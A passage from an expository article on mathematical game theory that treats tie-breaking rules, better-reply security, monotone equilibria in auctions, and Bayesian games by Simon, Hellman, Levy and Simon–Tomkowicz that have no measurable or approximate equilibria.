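Blume's equilibrium violates the assumption that higher types bid at least as much as lower types, because bidder 1's losing bids fall as its type rises. To restore their claim, Jackson and colleagues added a small chance, below 1 in 200, that there are two objects. If there are two, the auctioneer draws a number from [0, 6] and gives a free object to each bidder who bid more than that number. Every increase in a bid then raises the chance of winning something, so bids must rise with type, and no type-independent rule produces an equilibrium. Jackson and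 colleagues thus needed a specially built auction for the stronger claim, and they call the details of such examples "very delicate". The original auction still has no equilibrium under a coin toss, or under any type-independent rule that gives both bidders a chance of winning a tie.

### Making the tie-breaking rule part of the solution

If everyone knows that an object is worth 1/2 to bidder 1 and 1 to bidder 2, both can bid 1/2 in equilibrium as long as bidder 2 wins ties. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) cites a general result by Leo Simon (not the Simon of the earlier sections) and William Zame. They proved in 1990 that with complete information, where players have no private types, a mixed equilibrium always exists under some tie-breaking rule.

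With private information, a tie-breaking rule based on bids alone may not be enough, as the modified auction shows. Jackson and colleagues therefore let bidders send messages about their types, and the tie-breaking rule can depend on these messages. A solution is a tie-breaking rule and a set of strategies under which no bidder wants to change their bid or misreport their type. They prove that such solutions exist for a general class of games.

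The tie-breaking rule must induce honest reports, which limits the choice of rule. In the example, giving the object to the bidder who reports the higher type does not induce them. If both bidders bid b, a bidder of type t who reports r wins against all types below r and has an expected payoff of (5 + t − b)r − 2r². The best report is r = (5 + t − b)/4, which for any b differs from t for almost every t.

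A coarser rule works. Both bidders bid 3.5 and report "high" if their type is above 1/2 and "low" otherwise. A high report beats a low one, and a coin decides between equal reports. A bidder of type t then expects:

- 0.75t − 0.125 from reporting high;
- 0.25t + 0.125 from reporting low;
- just under t − 0.5 from a slightly higher bid, which always wins;
- 0 from a lower bid, which always loses.

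Reporting high is better than reporting low exactly when t is above 1/2, and for every t the better report beats both changes of bid, so this is an equilibrium. Any cutoff c between 1/3 and 2/3 also gives an equilibrium if the common bid is 3 + c.

The remedy makes the model much less realistic. Real auctioneers announce in advance how they will break ties, and do not ask tied bidders for their private information. To choose the cutoff, the auctioneer would have to know the distribution of types and the formula for values. The theorist has also partly designed the game, so its equilibrium is of little use for predicting behaviour under a given rule. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, object to redefining payoffs at the jumps, and give an example in which players in the resulting equilibrium use strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative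 whatever the others do.

One argument for this approach is that exact ties between real numbers are a feature of the model, and the tie-breaking rule may matter less than it seems. On a fine grid of bids, a bidder may win against some rival types and lose to others because their bids differ by one step. In the limit the bids coincide and no longer distinguish these types, much as the digit strategies of the previous section lost their common information. Bidders can restore the lost information by reporting it to the auctioneer.

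### Better-reply security

Philip Reny (1999) kept the rules of the game fixed and looked for conditions under which jumps in payoffs do not prevent an equilibrium from existing. Suppose that strategy profiles σᵏ converge to σ and that the payoffs at σᵏ converge to a list u, which may differ from the payoffs at σ. A game is better-reply secure if, for every such σ and u where σ is not an equilibrium, some player i has one strategy that earns more than uᵢ, by a fixed margin, whenever the others play strategies close to theirs in σ.

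This replaces the closed-graph property in the fixed-point argument. If the σᵏ are approximate equilibria whose errors shrink to zero, their limit σ is an exact equilibrium. Otherwise, some player could gain at least a fixed positive amount by deviating from σᵏ for every large k, which would contradict the shrinking errors.

*The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (2025) states Reny's theorem that a compact game has a mixed equilibrium if its mixed version is better-reply secure. It also gives two simpler properties that together suffice, payoff security and reciprocal upper semicontinuity. Payoff security means that each player can guarantee nearly its current payoff even if the others change their strategies slightly. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity means that one player's payoff can jump down in the limit only if another's jumps up.

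He and Yannelis (2016) and Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2018) extended this approach to Bayesian games. Reny's condition is hard to check directly when strategies are functions of types, so they put conditions on payoffs at given types and actions. They also assume absolute continuity of information. He and Yannelis require, roughly, a sequence of small deviations that does at least as well in the limit as the original action, with payoffs that jump at different points for different deviations. For example, a bidder at 3.5 could deviate to 3.5 + 1/k. The rival can't put much probability on every one of these bids, so ties become negligible for large k.

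Such deviations do not always exist. In the procurement game, bidding slightly below a tied bid does not provide one in part of the range of bids. The article mentions endogenous tie-breaking as an alternative.

Both theorems also require that the sum of all players' payoffs never drops suddenly in the limit. The auction of Jackson and colleagues violates this. The two bidders' values differ by 5(t₁ − t₂). If the higher type has been winning with a slightly higher bid and the bids become equal, the coin toss lowers total payoffs by 2.5 times the difference in types. Bidding slightly more does not protect a bidder either. Raising a bid of 3.5 slightly would win the object against low rival types, where winning is profitable, but also against high ones, where it is not.

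*Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* extends the approach to players whose beliefs do not come from a common prior. The surrogate game is an ordinary Bayesian game with independent types, so the theorems for discontinuous payoffs apply to it. The paper's example is a game between firms that choose quantities. *Carathéodory-type selection and random fixed point theorems for discontinuous correspondences* (2025) also drops continuity in actions, but proves existence through a fixed-point theorem for games that depend on a random state.

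### Strategies that rise with type

The theorems above show that equilibria exist in mixed strategies, but they don't describe those strategies. In an auction, we expect a bidder with a higher value to bid more. Athey (2001) used this idea to prove that equilibria exist in pure strategies.

The key assumption is single crossing. Suppose the other players use nondecreasing strategies. If a high action is at least as good as a lower one for some type, it must also be at least as good for every higher type, and strict preferences must carry over in the same way. In a first-price auction with independent private values, let P(b) be the probability that a bid b wins. For a bidder with value v, raising the bid from b′ to b″ changes the expected payoff by

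v[P(b″) − P(b′)] − [b″P(b″) − b′P(b′)].

The first bracket is never negative, so the gain rises with v and single crossing holds. Each bidder therefore has a nondecreasing best reply to nondecreasing strategies.

With finitely many bids, say m + 1, a nondecreasing strategy is determined by m ordered cutoffs in [0, 1], the types at which it moves up to the next bid. The lists of cutoffs form a compact convex set, single crossing makes the set of best replies convex, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium.

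The remaining step is to refine the grid of bids. By a theorem of Helly, every sequence of nondecreasing functions on [0, 1] with bounded values has a subsequence that converges at all but countably many points. To prove this, one first picks a subsequence that converges at every rational type. The limit at the rationals determines the limit at every other type except where the limit function jumps, and a nondecreasing function has at most countably many jumps. The theorem does not cover the digit strategies, which go up and down ever more often. Since nondecreasing strategies converge type by type along the subsequence, their products converge to the products of the limits, and only ties can still make expected payoffs jump.

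McAdams extended Athey's result in 2003 to types and actions with several dimensions. In 2011, Reny replaced convexity with the weaker property that the set of monotone best replies can be shrunk continuously to a point. Suppose f and g are two such replies in one dimension. We can start from f, switch to the higher of the two for all types above a cutoff, and lower the cutoff from 1 to 0. Reversing these steps with g in place of f then leads to g. Every strategy on the path is nondecreasing and a best reply.

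The auction of Jackson and colleagues also satisfies single crossing, because a bidder's own type affects its payoff only through the chance of winning. It has monotone equilibria on suitable grids, and the proof fails only in the limit as the grid becomes infinitely fine. Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the existence of pure strategy monotone equilibria in asymmetric first-price auctions*, showed that the proof works in the limit if each bidder's value does not fall with the others' signals. A bidder who profits from winning a tie then wants to bid slightly more, because the extra rivals it would beat have higher signals, which can only raise the object's value, so profitable ties disappear. In the auction of Jackson and colleagues, a higher bid also beats the types against whom the object is worth least.

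Reny and Zamir's bidders may differ from one another, and their signals may be affiliated, meaning roughly that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. Affiliation can break single crossing because a bidder's expected gain is then an average whose weights change with the bidder's type. In other games, single crossing can fail even when the weights are fixed. Suppose a higher action changes the payoffs of a low, a middle and a high type by −1, 3 and 1 against one rival, and by −2 for all three types against another. Both lists satisfy single crossing, but their sum, −3, 1 and −1, does not. Quah and Strulovici found the exact conditions under which such addition preserves single crossing, and used them to generalise Reny and Zamir's result.

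Reny and Zamir showed that in first-price auctions, single crossing can fail only at ties for the winning bid or at bids that lose money on average. They avoided ties by giving the bidders separate grids with no serious bid in common. To pass to the limit, they also needed a property of the uniform tie-breaking rule, which gives tied bidders equal chances. McAdams found in *Monotonicity in asymmetric first-price auctions with affiliation* (2007) that if a "priority rule" breaks ties, every mixed equilibrium has the same outcome as some monotone pure one.

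A monotone equilibrium can still be implausible. If bidder 1's value lies between 0 and 1, bidder 2's lies between 2 and 3, and bidder 2 wins ties, there is a monotone equilibrium in which both always bid 1.5. Bidder 1 bids more than the object is worth to them, but never wins and so never has to pay. Perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring each bidder's strategy to remain sensible when the others make small mistakes. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2025) proves that perfect monotone equilibria exist in a class of "generalized auctions" with discontinuous payoffs.

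### When approximate equilibria survive

Separate grids also show how close the auction of Jackson and colleagues comes to having an equilibrium. Suppose bidder 1 can bid only even multiples of a small number δ and bidder 2 only odd multiples, up to just above 6, the highest possible value. Ties cannot occur, each bidder has finitely many bids and types are independent, so this restricted auction has an equilibrium.

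Now suppose a bidder can choose any other bid x. If x lies between two neighbouring bids of the rival, the bidder's own grid contains a bid in the same gap, which wins in the same cases at a price within δ of x. If x equals one of the rival's bids, the coin toss gives the average of the payoffs from bidding just above and just below x, and one of the two neighbouring bids on the bidder's own grid earns at least that average minus δ. So no type can gain more than δ by bidding off its grid. The auction has an interim ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, although it has no exact equilibrium.

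This argument relies on having only two bidders, because with more, a bidder may have no bid of its own between two rivals' bids. For many bidders with affiliated types, *On monotone approximate and exact equilibria of an asymmetric first-price auction* (Prokopovych and Yannelis, 2019) proves that monotone approximate interim equilibria exist, even if a bidder's value does not strictly increase with its own type. It also gives two sets of conditions under which the limits of a sequence of these approximate equilibria are exact equilibria. *On monotone pure-strategy Bayesian-Nash equilibria of a generalized contest* (Prokopovych and Yannelis, 2023) studies monotone equilibria in contests related to the all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids.

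Jumps can rule out approximate equilibria as well. Khan and colleagues recall a zero-sum game by Sion and Wolfe (1957), in which the players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1. Player 1 receives −1 if y lies strictly between x and x + 1/2, 0 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Player 1 cannot guarantee an expected payoff above 1/3, and player 2 cannot hold that payoff below 3/7. If a zero-sum game has an ε-equilibrium, these two limits differ by at most 2ε, so this game has none for ε below 1/21. A player at the edge of the interval can move in only one direction, whereas a bidder can move away from a tie in either. If both players choose 1, for example, player 1 would gain by going higher, but 1 is the largest number allowed. Neither player has private information, so the payoffs alone rule out an approximate equilibrium.

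## What does a game with no approximate equilibrium look like?

Sion and Wolfe's game has no approximate equilibrium, but its players choose from a continuum of actions and their payoffs jump. Private information can also rule out approximate equilibria, even if each player has only two actions. Robert Simon published the first such game without a measurable equilibrium in 2003, and Ziv Hellman published one without even approximate interim equilibria in 2012. In both games, a player's best action depends on what another player would do at a neighbouring state, that player's best action depends on yet another state, and so on without end.

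### Simon's three players

A state in Simon's game is a sequence of the letters a and b, infinite in both directions, with each letter chosen by a fair coin toss. Player One cannot tell a sequence from its mirror image about position 0. Players Two and Three cannot tell it from its mirror image about the midpoint between positions 0 and 1. Each player considers the two possibilities equally likely. Reflecting a sequence about one centre and then the other shifts it by one position, so almost every common knowledge component is an endless chain of states. Player One confuses each state with its neighbour on one side, and Players Two and Three confuse it with its neighbour on the other.

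Each of the three players chooses L or R. Players Two and Three want to match Player One, who wants to avoid matching them. Player Two earns a bonus if everyone plays L, and Player Three earns one if everyone plays R, so L is Player Two's favourite action and R is Player Three's. When both play their favourites, Player One does better with L if the letter at position 0 is a, and with R if it is b.

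Simon shows that in equilibrium, at every state, at least one of Two and Three plays its favourite action for certain. A single number φ can therefore describe what both do at that state. It is 0 if both play their favourites, positive if Three sometimes plays L, and negative if Two sometimes plays R. It goes to plus or minus infinity as the two come closer to playing the same action for certain.

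Player One randomises only if it is indifferent between L and R. Simon scales φ so that Player One is indifferent exactly when the values of φ at its two possible states add up to 1 (if the letter is a) or −1 (if it is b). One step along the chain therefore turns φ into 1 − φ or −1 − φ, depending on a coin toss. Over two steps, φ rises by 2 with probability 1/4, falls by 2 with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same, so it follows a random walk along the chain.

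A measurable φ cannot do this. Its value would lie in some bounded interval with probability at least 9/10. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem equates long-run averages along a typical chain with probabilities, so φ would lie in that interval at at least 9/10 of the states on the chain. But the share of time a random walk spends in any bounded interval tends to zero.

The remaining chains are those on which Player One never randomises and φ is finite. Simon shows that either at most two states on such a chain stand out from the rest in a certain way, or someone's play alternates between L and R along the whole chain. A measurable rule can single out one or two states per chain only with probability zero. Otherwise, repeatedly shifting the set of chosen states would produce infinitely many sets of equal probability with too little overlap to fit into a total of 1. If Player One's play alternates,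 shifting one step along the chain maps the set of states where Player One plays L onto the set where Player One plays R, and a second shift maps it back. Any set that returns to itself after two shifts has probability 0 or 1. The L and R sets are disjoint and equally probable, so they cannot both have probability 1, and both must have probability 0. The same reasoning applies to Players Two and Three.

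In *The Banach–Tarski paradox and Bayesian games*, the abstract of a talk, Simon asked two questions that this result left open, whether all Bayesian games have ε-equilibria for every positive ε and what happens with only two players. The abstract states that zero-sum games all have equilibria, so they could not supply a counterexample. Hellman reports learning from Simon privately that Simon's own game has ε-equilibria for every positive ε, which rules it out too. This is plausible given the proof, because once φ is large, further steps barely change what Two and Three do, and small errors might be enough to stop the walk.

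### Hellman's two players

Hellman settled both questions with one game. A state consists of a level n = 1, 2, 3, … and an infinite sequence of signs x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …), each +1 or −1. Level n has probability 1/2ⁿ, and a fair coin determines each sign. Let Sx = (x₁, x₂, …) be the sequence without its first sign, and call (n + 1, Sx) the successor of (n, x). Every state has one successor, and every state above level 1 has two predecessors, which differ only in their first sign.

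The players are E, who is active at even levels, and O, who is active at odd levels. A player who is not active receives 0 whatever happens. Each information set contains one state at which the player is active, together with that state's predecessors, at which it is not. For example, E cannot tell apart the states

(2; +, −, +, …), (1; +, +, −, +, …) and (1; −, +, −, +, …).

E knows the sequence +, −, +, … but not whether another sign comes before it. If the first of these states is the true one, O considers the following states possible:

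(3; −, +, …), (2; +, −, +, …) and (2; −, −, +, …).

O is active only at the first of the three states, the successor of the true state. E's payoff at level 2 therefore depends on an action that O chooses with level 3 in mind, and O's payoff at level 3 depends on an action that E chooses with level 4 in mind.

A player assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three states in an information set. Prefixing a sign halves the probability of a set of sequences, but the level below is twice as likely, so each predecessor has the same weight as the active state. The only exceptions are O's types at level 1, which have no predecessors and know the state exactly. Each information set contains exactly one active state, so "the type at (n, x)" refers to the player who is active there.

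The payoffs of the active player depend on the first sign of the state and on both actions, U and D:

| First sign | Active player's action | Other player plays U | Other player plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | U | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −1 | U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 | D | 1 | 0 |

A type assigns probability 1/3 to its active state, so its expected payoff is a third of the entry in the table. Hellman's general construction triples all payoffs to cancel this factor, and the calculations below do the same. Types at level 1 then receive three times the entry, but their best action doesn't change. Let q be the probability that the type at the successor plays U. If the first sign is +1, U yields q and D yields 0.3, so the type's best action is to match a successor who plays U or D for certain. If the first sign is −1, U yields 0.7 and D yields q, so its best action is the opposite of such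 a successor's.

The two players know almost the whole sequence without error. If we read the signs as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, the players share a continuous signal, so absolute continuity of information fails. Unlike the players in Simon's game, neither player here can be sure of its own payoffs, because it usually cannot tell whether it is active. Hellman left open whether a game in which players know their own payoffs could lack an approximate interim equilibrium.

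The published version appeared in 2014, and Hellman presents its game as simpler than Simon's, with a shorter proof. Friedenberg and Meier (2015) restate the game with slight modifications in an *Online Appendix* to a later article. They replace the infinitely many levels with two copies of the set of sequences, one for each player. Each copy has probability 1/2, and dropping the first sign of a sequence in either copy now leads to the other. With this prior, the active state in an information set has probability 1/2 and its two predecessors have probability 1/4 each. The incentives do not change.

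### Why it has no exact equilibrium

The game would be easy to solve if it had a last level. If every type at level K had to play U, types at level K − 1 would play U if their first sign is +1 and D if it is −1. If we write +1 for U and −1 for D, their action is their first sign. At level K − 2, the action would be the product of the first two signs, and at level 1 it would be the product of the first K − 1 signs.

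As K grows, this product changes value more often from one sequence to the next, like the digit strategies that made the fixed-point argument fail. It converges weakly to a fair coin toss at every level. But if everyone tosses a fair coin, U yields 0.5 and D yields 0.3 for types with first sign +1, while U yields 0.7 and D yields 0.5 for types with first sign −1. All types would then prefer U, but if they all played U, those with first sign −1 would prefer D.

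This shows only that one way of finding an equilibrium fails. *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) gave the argument that rules out all measurable equilibria, for a related game described below. Applied to Hellman's game, the argument assumes that a measurable equilibrium exists and first shows that almost no type randomises in it.

If the type at the successor plays a pure action, the type at (n, x) has a unique best reply, which is also pure. A type can therefore randomise only if the type at its successor does. Moreover, two predecessors of the same state cannot both randomise. The one with first sign +1 is indifferent only if q = 0.3, and the one with first sign −1 only if q = 0.7. Let mₙ be the probability that a type at level n randomises, given that the state is at that level. Since the two predecessors of any state are equally likely, and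 at most one of them randomises,

mₙ ≤ mₙ₊₁/2.

Repeating this k times gives mₙ ≤ 1/2ᵏ for every k, so mₙ = 0. (In the published game, the same argument shows that the total probability of randomising is at most half of itself.)

Almost every type therefore plays a pure action a(n, x), which equals +1 or −1. Its best reply is the first sign times the successor's action, so

a(1, x) = x₀ · a(2, Sx) = x₀x₁ · a(3, S²x) = … = x₀x₁⋯xₖ₋₁ · a(k + 1, Sᵏx).

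If only the tenth sign of x changes, the product of the first ten signs changes, but the action at level 11 stays the same because it depends only on later signs. The action at level 1 must therefore switch between U and D. Changing any other single sign also switches the action at level 1.

Suppose someone knows the first k signs and wants to guess what O does at level 1. Sequences that agree on these k signs come in equally likely pairs that differ only in the next sign, and O plays U on one sequence in each pair and D on the other. Any guess is therefore right with probability 1/2, however large k is. A measurable strategy can't behave this way, because finitely many signs are enough to approximate any measurable event as closely as we like. For large k, the best guess would then be right with probability close to 1.

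Levy reaches the contradiction by swapping signs instead. Swapping two signs in a sequence changes either none or two of them, and two changes cancel out, so the action stays the same. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, an event has probability 0 or 1 if rearranging finitely many tosses in an infinite sequence of independent coin tosses never affects whether it occurs. The probability that O plays U would therefore have to be 0 or 1. But changing the first sign switches O's action between U and D, so the probability is 1/2.

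### Approximate equilibria

Hellman fixes an ε below 1/100 and derives the absence of interim ε-equilibria from Levy's theorem, without giving a separate proof. Levy's method also works directly in Hellman's game. In an ε-equilibrium, a type whose two actions differ in expected payoff by g can play the worse one with probability at most ε/g.

A type is nearly pure if it plays one of its actions with probability at least 0.95. The first case is that the type at the successor is nearly pure. If it plays U with probability at least 0.95, then U is better by at least 0.65 for a type with first sign +1, and D is better by at least 0.25 for a type with first sign −1. If it plays U with probability at most 0.05, then D is better by at least 0.25 for a type with first sign +1, and U is better by at least 0.65 for a type with first sign −1. In all four cases the type plays the worse action with probability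 below 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so it is nearly pure too. Small errors do not build up from level to level, because each type's preference is strong enough to keep its error below 0.05.

If q is at least 1/2, the predecessor with first sign +1 prefers U by at least 0.2, and if q is at most 1/2, the predecessor with first sign −1 does. So for every q, one of the two predecessors plays its worse action with probability below 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 and is nearly pure.

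The exact proof used these same two facts, with "pure" in place of "nearly pure". The probability that a type is not nearly pure at least doubles from each level to the next, so it is zero at every level. If a(n, x) now denotes the more likely action of the type at (n, x), then a(n, x) still equals the first sign times the more likely action at the successor. This action is a measurable function of the state if the strategy is, and the guessing argument applies unchanged. The game therefore has no interim ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/100. Without the tripled payoffs, the same calculation proves this for ε below 1/300.

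The conclusion concerns what each type could gain by deviating, so it does not rule out profiles in which the average gain is small. Levy (2020) notes in *On games without approximate equilibria* that both this game and Simon's have ex ante ε-equilibria for every positive ε.

Hellman also treats every type as a separate player, which turns the example into a game without private information. This game has a continuum of players with two actions each, and it has no ε-equilibrium either. David Schmeidler's 1973 proof that games with a continuum of players have equilibria applies only when no single player can affect anyone else's payoff. In Hellman's game, each player's payoff depends on the action of one particular other player.

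### Changing the payoffs or the beliefs

Hellman's example does not depend on its exact numbers, so a modeller has less reason to ignore it. If no payoff changes by more than δ, no type's gain from deviating changes by more than 2δ. An interim ε-equilibrium of the changed game would therefore be an interim (ε + 2δ)-equilibrium of the original, and none exists if ε + 2δ is below 1/100. Hellman states that the result also holds under sufficiently small changes to the players' probabilities of 1/3.

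According to Friedenberg and Meier, the exact result depends on only two properties of the payoffs. First, a type with sign +1 must want to match the other player, and a type with sign −1 must want to do the opposite. Second, the value of q that makes a type indifferent must differ between the two signs. If both signs had the same cutoff, say 1/2, everyone could toss a fair coin, every type would be indifferent, and the game would have a measurable equilibrium. With cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, no mixed action at the successor can keep both predecessors indifferent.

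Hellman's claim that the example is robust covers small shifts of probability among the states that a type already considers possible. It does not cover private noise in the players' signals, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that a little such noise brings a game within Milgrom and Weber's theorem. The noise moves each signal only slightly, but it changes beliefs as much as possible, since a type that used to put all its probability on three states would now spread it over a continuum and give those three states probability zero.

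### The game between generations

Hellman obtained the game by translating one of Levy's that is played over time. In Levy's game, one player in each generation chooses between L and R. The state again consists of a generation n and a sequence of signs, and only the first sign matters for the current choice. One action ends the game with a fixed payment, and the other passes the game to the next generation with the first sign removed. If the sign is +1, R ends the game and pays 0.3, while L pays nothing immediately. If it is −1, L ends the game and pays 0.7, while R pays nothing immediately. A player who passes the game on receives a payment in the next period if the successor plays L. Levy sets this payment so that it is worth exactly 1 after discounting.

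These are the payoffs in Hellman's table, with L in place of U and R in place of D. A strategy is stationary if it depends only on the current state. In a stationary equilibrium, each player would have to choose L or R by looking ahead to the next player, who looks ahead to the one after that, and so on.

The informal version has infinitely many players. Levy uses finitely many by having M players take turns, with M large enough that discounting makes a player's next turn almost irrelevant to the current choice. This leaves a small disturbance in the payoffs, so Levy needs tighter bounds than the direct argument for Hellman's game does. The disturbance is at most δ, where δ < 1/40, and ε < δ/20.

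Hellman's theorem turns every game in Levy's class into a Bayesian game between two players, one for the odd generations and one for the even. Moving to a later time in the original game corresponds to having different private information in the Bayesian game. The theorem matches each interim ε-equilibrium of the Bayesian game with a different stationary ε-equilibrium of the original, so if the original has none, neither does the Bayesian game. According to *Measurable Selection for Purely Atomic Games*, Hellman's game was influenced by Levy's, and Levy's by Simon's.

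The translation works only for stationary strategies, and Levy's game has equilibria in strategies that depend on the past. The first player can plan to play L, and each later player can keep or reverse the previous player's planned action according to the sign that play has just passed. Because these players know where the game began, they can work out everyone's action from there. In the Bayesian game, everyone acts once, at the same time, and the chain of successors has no end from which to reason backwards.

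### Equilibria that are not measurable

If the players of the Bayesian game could agree on a starting point, they would have an equilibrium too. Hellman constructs one within a single common knowledge component by starting at any state and having the type there play U. The successor's action must then be U if the first sign is +1 and D if it is −1, and the actions of the two predecessors follow in the same way. Because the component is countable, adding one neighbouring state at a time eventually covers it. The actions never conflict because only one path of successors and predecessors connects any two states. Starting with D instead reverses every action, so each component has exactly two pure equilibria.

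Doing this for all components at once gives an equilibrium of the whole game, in the sense that every type plays a best reply. By the proof above, this equilibrium cannot be measurable. Constructing it requires picking a starting state from each of uncountably many components, and no measurable rule can do this here. Knowledge structures that do allow such a rule are called smooth. As in Simon's game, the selection depends on the axiom of choice.

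The equilibria of the three-player game are non-measurable for a similar reason. Simon notes that in most formal languages for knowledge and belief, any statement about what the players know or believe picks out a measurable set of states, so no collection of such statements can determine how the players behave in equilibrium. They would have to coordinate on something they could not express in terms of what anyone knows or believes.

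Hellman's 2014 article also gives a second game, built on the first, that has no equilibrium even in non-measurable strategies. This matters because one might otherwise accept the first game's non-measurable equilibria, which make sense from each type's viewpoint. The added player mentioned in the opening section shows how such a game can work. This third player has no private information and two actions, passing and betting. Passing pays 1/4. Betting pays 1 if the state is at level 1 and O plays U there, and 0 otherwise. The payoffs of E and O do not depend on the third player, so in any equilibrium of the enlarged game, E and O must play an equilibrium of the original game.

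A small extension of the proof shows that O's strategy at level 1 is non-measurable in every such equilibrium. The third player's expected payoff from betting is then undefined, so the third player has no best reply and the enlarged game has no equilibrium.

Friedenberg and Meier (2017), in *The Context of the Game*, use Hellman's theorem to study a different problem, in which an analyst knows less than the players. The players may all understand that certain beliefs are impossible, while the analyst does not know this and uses a larger model that includes types with those beliefs. Friedenberg and Meier show that an equilibrium of the players' own model may not extend to an equilibrium of the larger model, even though the added types have no influence on the original types.

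In the players' own model, each type is certain of the other player's type, so its expected payoff is defined even if the other player's strategy is non-measurable. This model therefore has equilibria. Suppose the analyst adds a type that regards the other player's type as a random draw from the whole continuum. The original types assign the new type zero probability, so their equilibria remain the same. But the new type faces a non-measurable strategy, so its expected payoffs are undefined and it has no best reply that would complete the equilibrium.

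## Is it enough that players do nearly as well as possible on average?

Hellman's game has no interim ε-equilibrium for small ε, but it has an ex ante ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, because the weaker ex ante standard allows large mistakes if they are rare. But Simon and Tomkowicz found a three-player game that has no ex ante ε-equilibrium for any ε up to 1/1000.

### Cutting Hellman's game off at level 10

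Level n of Hellman's game has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the levels above 10 together have probability 1/1024. If every type above level 10 plays U, whatever its signs, the types at levels 1 to 10 can work out their best replies backwards, as they could if the game had a last level. The action at level 1 is then the product of the first ten signs. Each type uses at most ten signs, so the profile is measurable.

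Only types above level 10 can be making a mistake. Those with first sign +1 are not, since they match a successor who plays U. Those with first sign −1 get 0.7 and could get 1 by switching to D. With Hellman's tripled payoffs, they lose 0.9 at each state where they are active. Even a player who was active at every level above 10 would lose only 0.9 × 1/2 × 1/1024, or about 0.0004, on average. The profile is therefore an ex ante ε-equilibrium for an ε well below 1/1000, and raising the cutoff by one level halves the loss.

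Whether this is satisfactory depends on when players can still change their plans. A player who commits to a complete plan before learning its type loses almost nothing on average. But a player who learns that its type is above level 10 with first sign −1 knows it could gain 0.3 by changing its plan. Hellman and Levy quote Zamir's view that the ex ante model is "just an auxiliary construction for the analysis", which would make the interim standard the right one. The choice of standard matters little in finite games, but here the existence of an approximate equilibrium depends on it.

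### Structures that a few errors can cut

The types above level 10 that make mistakes ignore what their successors do, so nobody at a lower level has to look ahead indefinitely. Simon and Tomkowicz call such a set of types "a kind of firewall". Whether a small set is enough depends on how the states are linked.

A structure is amenable if, roughly, it contains finite pieces whose boundaries are as small as we like compared with the pieces. In Hellman's game, a state at level 10 and all the states that lead to it form a piece with 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1023 states. Only one link, from the state at level 10 to its successor, connects this piece to the rest of the component.

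The endless chains in Simon's game are amenable too, because a block of 1000 neighbouring states has only two links to the rest of its chain. The game has no levels, but we can cut the chains at states with a rare pattern of letters, such as ten a's in a row from position 0 onwards. Almost every chain contains infinitely many states with this pattern in both directions. If the players act arbitrarily at those states, each stretch between them is a finite game with its own equilibrium. Longer patterns are rarer, so we can make the probability of an error as small as we like. Hellman and Levy prove a general theorem of this kind for hyperfinite knowledge structures, those whose components are increasing limits of measurably chosen finite pieces.

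A tree in which every point has three neighbours is not amenable. Any connected piece with k points has 3k link ends at its points. The k − 1 links inside the piece use 2(k − 1) of these, so k + 2 links lead out of it, which is more than one per point. However large the piece, separating it from the rest of the tree would require errors at a large share of its points or their neighbours.

Simon and Tomkowicz write that they would not have expected to find a game without ex ante ε-equilibria unless they used a non-amenable structure. In *A measure theoretic paradox from a continuous colouring rule*, Simon and Tomkowicz (2022) explain that the two reflections in Simon's game generate an amenable group, while the 2018 game uses a non-amenable semigroup.

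### Three players and a tree of coin tosses

A state in the 2018 game consists of a colour, green or red with equal probability, and an infinite binary tree. Each node of the tree has a label, 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin flip. The nodes correspond to the finite words in two letters, with the empty word as the root. These words form the free semigroup with two generators under concatenation. Let T₁x and T₂x be the left and right subtrees of a tree x. The two subtrees are independent random trees of the same kind as x.

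The players are Green, Red 1 and Red 2, and each has two actions, 0 and 1. Green sees the tree but not the colour. Red 1 also sees a tree, but cannot tell whether it is the whole tree of a red state or the left subtree of a larger tree in a green state. Red 2 has the same problem with right subtrees. Both Red players consider the two cases equally likely.

A red player's payoff depends only on what happens at the red state in its information set, and it receives nothing if it fails to match Green there. If the root label is 0, Red 1 receives 300 when it and Green both play 0 and 100 when they both play 1, while Red 2 receives 100 and 300 respectively. If the root label is 1, these rewards are swapped between the two red players.

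Green's payoff depends only on the green state. If the tree there is x, Red 1 sees T₁x and Red 2 sees T₂x. Green's payoffs are as follows, with Red 1's action listed first:

| Root label | Green's action | Reds play 0, 0 | Reds play 0, 1 | Reds play 1, 0 | Reds play 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 | 2000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1000 | 2000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 2000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2000 | 0 | 0 | 1000 |

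Against pure actions, Green does best to add up the two red actions and the root label, and to play 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Since the red players copy what Green does at the trees they see, Green's action a(x) should satisfy

a(x) = a(T₁x) + a(T₂x) + root label of x (modulo 2).

Simon and Tomkowicz call this the parity rule. Hellman's game has a similar rule, except that each action depends on one successor instead of two.

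The second successor defeats the firewall. Suppose Green ignores the rule on a set of trees with probability δ, and let sₙ be the probability that these errors settle Green's action at x within n steps. For this to happen, either x itself must lie in the error set, or the errors must settle the actions at both T₁x and T₂x within n − 1 steps. The subtrees are independent, so

sₙ ≤ δ + sₙ₋₁².

Starting from s₀ = δ = 0.01, the bound never rises above 0.0102, so errors on 1% of trees determine the action on only slightly more than 1%. With a single successor, the last term would be sₙ₋₁ instead of its square, and each step could add another δ until errors determined the action almost everywhere.

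### Why the players hardly ever randomise

This comparison does not yet rule out an approximate equilibrium, because the players could also randomise or spread small errors over many types. To exclude these possibilities, we take any measurable profile that is an ex ante 1/1000-equilibrium. As in the proof for Hellman's game, a type is nearly pure if it plays one action with probability at least 0.95, and otherwise it mixes. A preference is clear if one action is better than the other by at least 80.

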